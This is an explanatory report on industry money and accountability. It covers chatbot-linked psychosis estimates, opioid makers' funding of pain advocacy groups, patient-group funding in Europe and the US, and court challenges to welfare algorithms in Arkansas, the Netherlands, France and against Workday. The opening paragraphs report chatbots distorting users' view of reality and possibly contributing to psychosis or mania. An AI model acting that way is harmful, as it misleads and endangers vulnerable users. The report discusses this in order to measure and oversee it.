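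Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*. This category includes distorting a user's view of reality. The rate is per conversation, not per person. A thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand users with one each or from 20 users with 50 each, and those 20 would probably be in much more danger.

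OpenAI has counted people instead, estimating in October 2025 that about 0.07% of those who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to more than half a million people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm that the chatbot caused. Outsiders can count images that people post publicly, but they cannot check this estimate, because OpenAI holds the private chats and decides what counts as a sign.

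People with such experiences also have no obvious authority to report them to. The Yellow Card scheme covers medicines and medical devices, not general-purpose chatbots. In the United States, several people have complained of delusions to the Federal Trade Commission, but it is a consumer protection agency that takes complaints about every kind of business. Doctors can publish individual cases. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that psychiatrists in San Francisco published what was probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal.

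To estimate how much psychosis chatbots cause, researchers would need to compare psychiatric admissions among heavy users with those among similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. The mesh researchers could get hospital records, without patients' names, from a public body. Chatbot researchers would also need usage records that only the companies hold, which a legislature could require them to share. Human Line's members can share their own logs, but not those of heavy users who stayed well.

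## Opioid makers and the pain patient groups they funded

Unlike the women who campaigned against vaginal mesh, American groups for people with chronic pain often had company backing. Makers of opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl, gave these groups millions of dollars during an epidemic of addiction and overdose. Opioid overdoses killed 42,000 Americans in 2016, according to Reuters' *Opioid makers paid millions to advocacy groups*, though many of those who died had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl rather than prescribed pills.

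Some of the groups played down the danger of opioids. But they also spoke for patients who needed pain relief, and later evidence supported part of what they said about those patients.

### The American Pain Foundation

The American Pain Foundation described itself as the country's largest advocacy group for pain patients. In 2010 it raised about $5 million, nearly 90% of it from drug and device companies, according to ProPublica's *The Champion of Painkillers* (December 2011). It argued in guides for patients, journalists and policymakers that people exaggerated the risk of addiction and that doctors prescribed too few opioids.

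On 8 May 2012 the Senate Finance Committee opened an investigation into opioid makers and the groups they supported. The foundation announced the same day that it was dissolving "due to irreparable economic circumstances", according to ProPublica's *Senate Panel Investigates Drug Company Ties to Pain Groups*. The investigation was probably not the cause, because the board had reportedly voted to dissolve on 3 May after failing to close a budget gap (RAPS's *Senators Launch Investigation into Dubious Market* (2012)). Whatever caused the gap, the foundation got 90% of its money from one industry and could not have lasted long without it.

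### The Senate's figures

The most detailed account of the money is *Fueling an Epidemic*, which Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, published in February 2018. It covers payments by five companies between 2012 and 2017. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paid about $4.2 million. Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray for cancer pain, paid $3.1 million, and Depomed paid $1.1 million. Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company like the mesh maker Ethicon, paid $465,000, and Mylan paid $20,000.

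| Recipient | What it was | Amount, 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---:|
| US Pain Foundation | Patient group | $2.9 million |
| Academy of Integrative Pain Management | Professional society | $1.3 million |
| American Academy of Pain Medicine | Doctors' society | $1.2 million |
| American Pain Society | Society of researchers and clinicians | $963,000 |
| National Pain Foundation | Patient charity | $563,000 |
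| Washington Legal Foundation | Free-market law group | $500,000 |
| American Chronic Pain Association | Patient group | $417,000 |
| Seven others | Various | $1.0 million |

Opioid makers' payments to the groups total almost $9 million. The headline of Associated Press' *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018) is slightly wrong because its figure includes payments to doctors connected with the groups. Much of the money went to doctors' societies rather than patients' organizations. The US Pain Foundation's total includes a single $2.5 million contribution from Insys in 2017 to a program that helped cancer patients pay for medicine. The contribution helped those patients, but it also made drugs like the one Insys made easier to sell.

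McCaskill's report described groups that issued guidance promoting opioids for chronic pain and lobbied against laws restricting them. The American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society, for example, jointly endorsed opioids for chronic pain in 1997 and issued treatment guidelines in 2009. Such guidelines probably mattered more than lobbying, because doctors unsure what to prescribe can rely on them.

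The report also said that the groups may have played a role in the epidemic. That is plausible, but the report's payment figures can't show it, because they cover 2012 to 2017 and American opioid prescribing peaked around 2012. Explaining the earlier rise would require payment records from the 1990s and 2000s. The figures are more useful for studying the later dispute over what the government should do about the epidemic.

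### The fight over the prescribing guideline

In March 2016 the CDC published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised primary care doctors to try other treatments first, start with low doses, and generally avoid going above the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day. The guideline was voluntary, but insurers and state governments could turn its advice into rules.

Several of the funded groups had attacked the CDC's draft guideline. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the agency had broken federal law by consulting its expert advisers in private. Critics of the guideline wrote in Pallimed, a palliative care blog, that the CDC had first planned to give the public two days to comment and later allowed 30. Two days was far too short, regardless of who paid for the complaint.

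Researchers then compared the comments with the commenters' funding. One of them told Pacific Standard, in *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*, that about 80% of the organizations they examined supported the draft, but that opposition was much more common among those with ties to opioid makers. Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020) obtained the figures for patient groups alone for their BMJ review, *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*. Fifteen of the 17 groups without funding from opioid makers supported the guideline, compared with four of the nine groups with such funding. If support were unrelated to funding, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time. None of the nine mentioned the funding in its comments.

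The researchers weren't neutral. Two of them had written to the CDC declaring their "unqualified support" for the guideline. One of them, Andrew Kolodny, had founded an anti-opioid group that helped draft it, according to Pain News Network's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*. The critics in Pallimed add that members of Kolodny's group had relationships with law firms suing opioid makers. These ties are a good reason to check the study's classifications, which anyone can do because the comments are public.

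### The case for the pain groups

The drugmakers told the Associated Press that they had not set conditions on how groups spent the money or forced them to promote painkillers. The American Academy of Pain Medicine said its policies prohibit outside influence on its positions. It also said it supported the CDC guideline, which is some evidence that it did not simply follow its sponsors.

The federal government spent little on pain research, and painkiller makers were often the only funders available to pain groups. When the American Pain Foundation closed, people filled its Facebook page with comments about losing a community that understood them (Warner, *Major pain-advocacy group dissolves*, 2012). The columnist Judy Foreman also regretted the closure in her article *Pain Foundation's Drug Money Was A Shame, But So Is Group's Demise* (2012).

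The best argument in the groups' favour came later, when some doctors treated the guideline's dose advice as a limit and cut patients off or quickly reduced their doses. In 2019 the FDA warned that sudden cuts had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The CDC revised the guideline in 2022 after such reports, as Pat Anson notes in *JAMA: Patients on Long-Term Opioids Often ‘Irrational’*. In the new version, the CDC asks doctors to decide with the patient whether to reduce a dose.

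In a 2021 study in the medical journal JAMA, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed about 113,000 patients on stable, fairly high opioid doses. After doctors started reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses stayed the same. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the patients but could not rule out that doctors were quicker to cut the doses of patients who already worried them.

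A group that warned against rigid dose limits in 2016 was therefore warning about a real danger, whatever its reasons. But the danger of stopping opioids suddenly does not show that they are a safe way to start treating chronic pain. If anything, it is a reason for more caution about starting them, because a patient who becomes dependent may find it hard to stop.

### Company money across patient groups

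Many other patient groups take drug companies' money, though few depend on it as heavily as the American Pain Foundation did. In a 2017 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Matthew McCoy and colleagues used tax records and groups' websites to examine 104 of the largest American patient groups. They found that 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies and 36% had an executive from these industries on the board. Of the 59 groups for which they could establish the amount, 23 received at least $1 million, but only 11 got a tenth or more of their income from these companies.

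Fabbri and colleagues reviewed studies whose figures ranged from 20% to McCoy's 83%. The studies covered different kinds of groups and used different methods, so the reviewers did not calculate an average.

*Drug firms finance Europe's patient groups with multi-million donations* (Matthews, Rico and Buzzoni, 2024), an investigation for the journalists' organization Investigate Europe, added up the payments that 33 drug companies disclosed for 2022. It covered the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland, and found more than 11,000 payments to over 3,000 groups, totaling €110 million. The companies decide what they disclose and how, so the real total is probably higher.

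Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski (2024), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland*, collected the same kind of disclosures for Poland alone from 2012 to 2020. Thirty-three companies reported giving €13.7 million to 273 organizations, ten of which received 46% of the money. More than half of the organizations had ties to only one company. Nearly half of the links between a company and a group appeared in only one year, so many groups could not have relied on the money.

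To see how much a group would lose if it offended its sponsors, one has to compare totals like these with the group's income. *A “patient-industry complex”?* (Ozieranski, Pitter and colleagues, 2022) does so for 398 British charities that had taken money from drug companies. The median charity got 0.8% of its income from them, and only 18 got more than half. Unless companies left a great many payments out of their reports, most British patient groups could afford to lose the industry's money. The median was 6.4% for charities that did only advocacy, which are the ones most likely to take part in a regulator's consultation.

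### How money can work without instructions

The drugmakers may be telling the truth when they deny setting conditions, since a company can choose to fund groups that already agree with it and need no instruction. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (2024) reports evidence that companies fund patient groups when they have a drug coming up for review, and even help start new ones. In Poland, Pfizer gave €1.1 million to an organization concerned with meningococcal and pneumococcal infections, and it sells vaccines against both. Claudia Wild, who heads an Austrian institute that assesses medical treatments, told Matthews and colleagues that altruistic companies could pay into a central pot without knowing which group got the money.

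Selective funding also affects which groups last. Suppose ten pain groups are enthusiastic about opioids and ten are wary, and companies fund only the enthusiasts. Ten years later, eight of the funded groups are still operating, but only three of the others are. A regulator who consults pain groups will find eight out of eleven in favour of opioids, although no group has changed its position.

The money can also disappear for reasons unrelated to a group's work. The Academy of Integrative Pain Management, the second-largest recipient in McCaskill's report, announced in January 2019 that it was closing. Companies that feared opioid lawsuits were dropping their support for pain organizations, according to a comment in Dynamic Chiropractic's *Did Big Pharma Shut Down Leading Integrative Pain Management Organization?*. The academy had also promoted non-drug treatments, so people who wanted those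 lost an advocate.

When a sponsor's money pays for a group's staff, a director who thinks about criticizing the price of the sponsor's drug has to consider that staff could lose their jobs, even if the sponsor applies no pressure. The International Federation of Psoriasis Associations gets almost all its money from drug firms. It says that only its mission guides its work and that it is trying to find other donors. Having them would make it easier for the group to criticize a sponsor.

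Companies and groups also work together on projects, and people who work together tend to start seeing things the same way. In a Dutch survey that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, 36 of 96 groups said companies had contacted them, on average 3.4 times in two years. Some companies asked them to promote a drug or distribute an article about one, and others offered to pay for information campaigns. The same number of groups had asked companies for support.

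The British group All About Obesity received €46,000 from Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, to help launch its website. Its founder sits on one of the company's expert panels and has praised Wegovy in the press. The group says it has full editorial control, and the founder rightly points out that a company's profit does not make the science wrong. But someone who regularly hears the company's account of a drug may know its benefits better than its problems, such as the weight that usually returns when patients stop taking it.

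The influence may show mainly in what a group leaves out. One study in the BMJ review checked the websites of 16 consumer groups for 17 pieces of information about the possible harms of breast screening, such as false alarms. Groups without industry money included an average of 10, and groups with it included 3.7. With so few groups, the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a reader who checked only whether a funded group's statements were true could have missed the omissions.

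### Whether the money changes what groups say

Funded groups often take positions that suit their sponsors. Fabbri and colleagues found four studies of this question, and all four generally supported that conclusion. In one, all six industry-funded groups supported a European proposal to let drug companies give patients more information, while none of the five unfunded groups did. But the two sets of groups hardly differed on two related questions about advertising. The reviewers rated the evidence very low in quality and warned that sponsors might have picked groups that already agreed with them.

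To show that money changed a position, a researcher would have to know what the group would have said without it. Economists have come closest by studying comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) linked these comments to grants from corporate foundations. A grant of at least $5,000 made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment, within a year, on a rule the donor also commented on, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school. For example, if 2 in 100 non-profits would have commented without a grant, about 3.5 in 100 would comment after receiving one. Their comments also resembled the donor's in wording, and this was not because they used the same words to disagree.

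Bertrand and colleagues accounted for companies' tendency to fund groups with similar interests, so their result is much stronger than a simple comparison of funded and unfunded groups. But a company might still give to a friendly group when an important rule is coming up. The grant would then pay for the time to write a comment without changing the group's opinion. The study is therefore good evidence that money affects which groups take part, but weaker evidence that it changes their opinions.

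When charities that had recently received grants from a company commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments. An official who hears the same argument from a company and a charity may reasonably treat the charity's comment as independent confirmation. As Bertrand and colleagues point out, the grants are legal and tax-exempt but hard to trace, so the official may not know that the company has paid the charity.

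Most corporate giving probably has no such purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by most of the same economists, estimates that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. Even that share was 2.5 times what companies' political action committees gave to candidates each year.

### The letter on Medicare prices

A current dispute shows how easy it is to claim too much from funding figures. Since 2022, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, has been able to negotiate some drug prices. Negotiated prices can apply to small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, from nine years after approval. A bill called the EPIC Act would extend that wait to 13 years, the same as for biologics (drugs made from living cells). In September 2025, 74 organizations signed a letter supporting the bill.

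For the Public Citizen report *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation*, Knievel and Claypool (2026) searched the websites of the 74 signatories and found that at least 54 (73%) had financial or partnership ties to drug companies. One of them, Patients Rising, lists Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, among its backers.

McCoy and colleagues had found industry funding at 83% of large American patient groups, so a letter signed by large groups chosen at random might have had just as many funded signatories. The comparison is rough because some signatories are small, some are not patient groups, and websites don't list every donor. To show a link between money and support for the bill, Knievel and Claypool would also have had to count the ties of groups that opposed it or declined to sign. Public Citizen campaigns for Medicare negotiation, so it has a side in the dispute.

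The report's better argument is that the longer wait would hurt patients. The wait would have kept Medicare from negotiating prices for five of the first ten drugs in the program, and patients who take such drugs would pay more for longer. A patient group can sincerely believe that higher prices will pay for better drugs later. But it is asking its own members to pay those prices, so it should tell them and Congress which companies fund it.

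### What safeguards can do

Voluntary disclosure works badly. In four studies published between 2008 and 2012, only 27% of industry-funded groups mentioned the funding on their websites. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) compared groups' websites, companies' websites and the declarations groups made to the national drug agency, and found all three incomplete and inconsistent. European drug companies follow a code written by their own trade association, which says that self-regulation adapts faster than law. The code requires companies to keep only the last three years of payments public, and some companies block downloads of the data.

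Disclosure rules seem to help a good deal. At FDA advisory hearings, 20 of 22 funded cancer groups disclosed their ties, compared with none of the nine groups that commented on the CDC's opioid guideline. Fabbri and colleagues attribute the gap to the agencies' different disclosure policies. The samples are small, but an agency can easily ask everyone who comments on a rule who pays them, including groups that take money from AI companies.

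Requiring companies to publish every payment would usually take a law. McCaskill proposed one for opioid makers in 2018 (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *McCaskill Report Shows 1.6 Billion Opioid Doses Entered Missouri from 2012-2017* (2018)). The Finance Committee's leaders later recommended that Open Payments, the federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors, also cover payments to non-profits, according to Pain News Network's *Senate Report Finds Opioid Makers Paid Millions to Non-Profits*. The BMJ's *Strategies needed to prevent biases that could favour corporate interests* (2020), an editorial published with the BMJ review, also called for mandatory disclosure. In January 2026 most American non-profits still did not have to name their corporate donors. Disclosure helps an official decide how much weight to give a group's comment, but there is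 little evidence that it makes the group more independent.

A limit on industry money would deal with dependence directly. Most groups could manage under one, since 322 of the 398 British charities got less than 10% of their income from drug companies. It would hurt groups with few other donors. The European Haemophilia Consortium says it relies mainly on companies partly because public funds go to more common conditions. An Italian lung cancer charity told Matthews and colleagues that other businesses avoid it because of the stigma of smoking. No study in the BMJ review tested whether groups with a funding policy take more independent positions than groups without one.

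Another approach is to take money from many companies. The European Patients Forum gets two-thirds of its income from industry, but no private funder provides more than 5% of its budget. It must therefore have at least 14 industry donors, and losing any one of them would reduce its budget by at most 5%. This should make it easier to criticize a particular drug, especially if other donors sell competing ones. Having many donors helps much less on issues like Medicare negotiation, where the companies share the same interest. The argument is sensible, but it rests more on theory than on comparisons of groups with one donor and groups with many.

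Public money could replace company money, but in Poland it has mostly added to it. Taxpayers there can direct 1.5% of their income tax to registered public benefit organizations. Of the 273 groups in Makowska and colleagues' study, 148 had this status, and they still received two-thirds of the drug companies' money. The typical payment to these groups was smaller than to the others (€2,831 compared with €3,594), but the public money may not be the reason.

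Some groups refuse drug companies' money. YoungMinds, a British mental health charity, does so because it wants people to trust its advice, and Salud Mental, which represents more than 300 Spanish associations, made the same choice in 2018 after an intense debate. But addiction and mental health groups attract little industry money anyway, and together received only about 2% of the €110 million. A haemophilia group would give up far more by refusing, and if it turned to the government instead, it would depend on the same authorities it lobbies to pay for treatment.

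## Welfare algorithms challenged in court by legal-aid and rights groups

Legal-aid lawyers and rights groups have gone to court over software that governments use to allocate benefits or look for fraud. In Arkansas and the Netherlands, they won without showing how often the software was wrong. A judge has less reason to wonder who paid for their arguments than an official has when reading a pain group's comment, because both sides in court must back their claims with law and evidence.

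### How Arkansas allocated care

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people in Arkansas wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to set their weekly hours of help. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and stiff hands and uses a wheelchair, got 56 hours, the most the program allowed.

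In January 2016 the state switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The federal Medicaid agency had approved a new home-care program, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The tool worked as follows:

1. A nurse asked the person a long list of standard questions.
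2. Software used some of the answers to put the person in one of about two dozen groups with similar needs.
3. Each group had a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not change.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' client leaflet, *ARChoices*, lists some of the answers that affected a client's hours, including whether the client used a ventilator, had pressure sores, multiple sclerosis or a fever, and needed help turning over in bed or using the toilet. The question about eating concerned getting food into the mouth, not cooking it, so a client who mentioned only trouble with cooking might end up in a group with fewer hours.

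The software gave Dobbs 32 hours, a cut of 43%, although her condition had not improved. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the program faced cuts of 20% to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who led the fight against the tool. Some clients lay in their own waste or got bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article in The Verge, reports that the state replied that many people had gained hours and that the new assessment was "much more objective". Recipients said the state could not produce data on the changes in either direction, so De Liban's figures are hard to check. The state's complaint about the old system was reasonable, since two nurses can give different hours to people with the same needs. But a fixed rule treats similar people alike only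 if its questions cover what matters. A small difference in the answers could also move someone into another group and cut their care by many hours a week.

### What the lawyers found

Legal Aid of Arkansas is a non-profit law office for people who can't afford a lawyer. One of its first clients in the dispute was Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state could not cut her benefits until it sent her a notice that adequately explained why. Jacobs died eleven days later, aged 90, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

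In Jacobs's case, De Liban also questioned Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped design the tool. De Liban asked him in court to work out from Jacobs's assessment which group she belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation and agreed to restore her hours.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes other mistakes that came out during the litigation. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems with diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect hours for hundreds of people, mostly too few. An assessor had recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. Better programming would not have fixed that last mistake, since the software worked as intended and the question was badly chosen.

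A client could hardly have found the coding errors from her letter, because she would have needed to know the rules, the answers the nurse had entered and how the software combined them. But a handful of errors does not establish an error rate. Estimating one would have required recalculating a representative sample of cases and the harder task of deciding how many hours each person needed.

### A ruling about public notice

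In January 2017, seven beneficiaries brought another suit through Legal Aid, this time in state court. One was Bradley Ledgerwood, a former alderman with cerebral palsy whose parents were his paid carers. A nurse had assessed him as needing 56 hours of care a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

The suit challenged how the state had adopted the tool. The plaintiffs argued that the department had not first given the public proper notice and a chance to comment, as Arkansas requires when an agency makes a new rule. The trial court temporarily barred the department from using the new method on them. The state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017, finding that the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win and could suffer serious harm in the meantime (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v.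 Ledgerwood (Majority)*).

On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the public notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). He did not have to decide whether Dobbs needed 32 hours or 56, or whether the algorithm worked well.

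This made the case much easier to win, but a state that loses over procedure can follow the procedure and keep the algorithm. The Arkansas department tried a shortcut by proposing an emergency rule, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week. A few days later Griffen again ordered the department to stop and told its lawyers to explain why they should not be held in contempt of court, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

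The department could not easily go back to the old system either. A federal Medicaid official wrote in an email, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, that the state "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours. Griffen could forbid the algorithm, but the state also had to meet the conditions of the federal agency, which helped pay for the program.

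Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned his order in April 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in a dissent that the department appeared to have got around the May ruling "by running to the legislature" (quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

### After the Arkansas ruling

By then the state had replaced the algorithm with a new assessment, carried out by a contractor, which also cut hours, so Legal Aid went to court again. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes the case of Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukemia. According to her lawsuit, her care fell from 33 hours a week to 24, and she had to skip about one meal a day. The cut took effect while her appeal was pending, although she had ticked a box asking to keep her benefits until it ended.

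The 2017 suit asked the court to declare the rule invalid, which would not compensate anyone for months without enough care. In the Jacobs case, Legal Aid itself recovered more than $80,000 in fees and costs, about half of what it had requested. The federal government funds much of Legal Aid's work on conditions that include a ban on class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The ban mattered less than it might have because an order against the rule also protected people who had never contacted a lawyer.

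Similar tools are still in use. De Liban now runs TechTonic Justice, one of four non-profits backing a lawsuit in Nebraska over an assessment that reduces home care for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The plaintiff, Nicholas Bessey, wants the court to stop the state from using its current process and require an objective one that complies with state law and the Constitution, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. Given what happened in Arkansas, this demand is more realistic than a return to nurses' discretion.

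### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities and national agencies could ask for a project covering, for example, one neighbourhood. A government data bureau then linked their records on residents, which could cover work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and compared the result with a risk model. After officials removed obvious errors, the minister reported the "high-risk" people to the agencies and put their names in a register.

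A report gave officials a reason to investigate someone but did not establish fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the state did not have to tell people that it had analysed their data, or actively inform those it had reported. A person under investigation might therefore never learn why officials had picked her.

The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued over SyRI in 2018 with several other groups and two private individuals, and the country's largest trade union confederation joined them. Dutch law lets an association sue to protect a general interest it exists to defend, so nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged them. That would have been very hard because the names of the people flagged were secret.

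The Hague District Court (2020) based its ruling of 5 February on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate reason for a government to interfere with private life. But the interference must be proportionate, and the law must contain enough safeguards against abuse.

The state refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators or the exact data, even to the judges, because people who knew them might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The claimants suspected that the system was learning from data and building profiles of its own. The state denied this, and the court could not check. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, having found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in the words of de Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention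 on Human Rights*.

The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since officials had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It had no figures on how many of the flagged people were honest, and it didn't need them because Article 8 required the state to justify the interference. The claimants could win because the state's secrecy weakened its case by preventing anyone outside the government from judging how well SyRI worked.

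This reasoning went further than the Arkansas ruling. To fix the problem, the Dutch government would have had to write a law with real safeguards. Announcing the same secret system again with better publicity would not have been enough.

### What the Dutch ruling left undone

The court refused to order the state to disclose the models it had used or destroy the data it had collected, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*. The people SyRI had reported received no compensation from the case. In April 2020 the government announced it would not appeal.

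The privacy group Privacy First, one of the claimants, writes in *SyRI risk profiling* that the lawsuit had already led several municipalities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019. But Rotterdam kept scoring welfare recipients with its own model until 2021. The Dutch parliament later passed a broader law on data-sharing between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

In a separate scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In December 2020 the government promised each of them at least €30,000 in compensation. These parents had received repayment demands and could show how the accusations had harmed them, whereas most people in SyRI's files did not know they were there. The compensation also came from a political decision, as it would have to for the British women with mesh injuries.

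### The French family-benefits score

A case in France may test the discrimination question that the Dutch court left open. The national family benefits fund, known as CNAF, uses an algorithm to choose which recipients to check. Every month it analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The score is higher for people who have a low income, are unemployed, or receive the minimum income benefit or disability benefits.

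La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked CNAF to stop. CNAF did not reply, and French law treats an agency's silence as a refusal after a set time. According to a later brief by La Quadrature du Net, the group and 14 others, including Amnesty International France, challenged that refusal in October 2024. They brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on data protection and discrimination grounds. Ten more organizations have since joined, including the trade union CGT.

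The French claimants have much more evidence than the Dutch ones had. La Quadrature du Net used public records law to get the source code of older versions of the algorithm, though CNAF refused to release the version then in use. In October 2025 the French ombudsperson told the court that the algorithm discriminated. The claimants also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by their account, recognized discriminatory effects.

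On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of a new model, but this did not settle the dispute, partly because the case concerns the 2018 model that the new one was replacing. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had requested the older code on 28 January and was still waiting for an answer.

CNAF calls the new algorithm "more transparent" and has set up an ethics committee that includes benefit users' associations. In its April 2026 press pack, it reported detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. That total does not show how much of the fraud CNAF found by using the score, or whether another way of choosing whom to check would have worked as well.

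The best defence of scoring is that mistakes are more common in some groups. For example, mistakes in income-based benefits are more likely when a person's income keeps changing. Suppose 5% of all recipients have been overpaid, but 20% of those with the highest scores have. A thousand random checks would find about 50 overpayments, while a thousand targeted checks would find about 200. Random checks would also trouble more people whose payments were correct (950 instead of 800), but they would spread the burden across richer and poorer families. They would also show how common mistakes are in each group, which targeted checks can't do because an agency that mostly checks poor families will find most mistakes there.

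At a working group in November 2025, CNAF's own advisers warned of a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe and predicted that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, according to the minutes (CNAF, 2025).

The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the European Union's highest court. No ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026, and CNAF is still scoring families. La Quadrature du Net (2026) has started another case over the thousands of benefit checks that CNAF's local offices carry out each year at the police's request.

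### Why companies are harder to sue

All these claimants relied on duties that governments have and most companies don't. Dobbs knew about the 24-hour cut to her care because the state had to tell her. The US Constitution requires governments to give people notice and a chance to object before taking away a benefit they are already entitled to. A rejected job applicant hasn't lost anything she already had, and American employers generally don't have to give her a reason.

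Credit and insurance fall in between. An American lender must give its main reasons for refusing a loan, and an insurer must tell a customer if it charged more because of a credit report. A person can use this to spot a mistake in her own file. But a lender does not have to hand over its model, and its reasons won't show her how it treats other people.

Records laws usually cover only public bodies. La Quadrature du Net could ask CNAF for source code, but a bank could refuse the same request by calling its code a trade secret. A company can also replace its hiring software without public notice, so it can't lose in court for failing to give notice, as Arkansas did. In the Dutch case, the government had to justify its secret model under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states. Someone who accuses a private employer of discrimination normally has to produce evidence first,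 and the employer or its supplier holds most of it.

### Mobley v. Workday

People can still challenge a private company's algorithm in court, as an American lawsuit against Workday shows. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

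Workday objected that it was not the employer. In 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his age claim. The judge treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, despite the company's argument that its tools worked differently for different employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The applicants' common injury was losing the chance "to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

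This helps because a single rejected applicant can't see a pattern. But applicants don't know whether the software judged them, so the lawyers had to design an unusual way to find those affected. A person needs to know only that she was over 40 when she applied through Workday. An administrator then checks whether the employer had switched on the AI features. In Arkansas, by contrast, the state already had a list of everyone in the program.

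Mobley also has to prove more than the Arkansas plaintiffs did. His main theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it shuts out a protected group at a much higher rate than others, even if nobody intended it. To prove this, he needs statistics on who applied and whom the software recommended. Workday could then defend the practice by showing a legitimate reason for it. The court has to examine what the algorithm does, which Griffen did not have to do.

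The law is also less settled. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, and Workday asked the California court to follow them, HR Dive reported. The federal employment commission supported Mobley earlier in the case but later deleted the guidance it had cited. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, has since defended the theory in Mobley's case (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

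Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that claims over race, sex, disability and age have survived motions to dismiss. But in June 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued Workday, the court was still deciding which claims could go forward, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). By contrast, the Arkansas plaintiffs won their main ruling in about 16 months.

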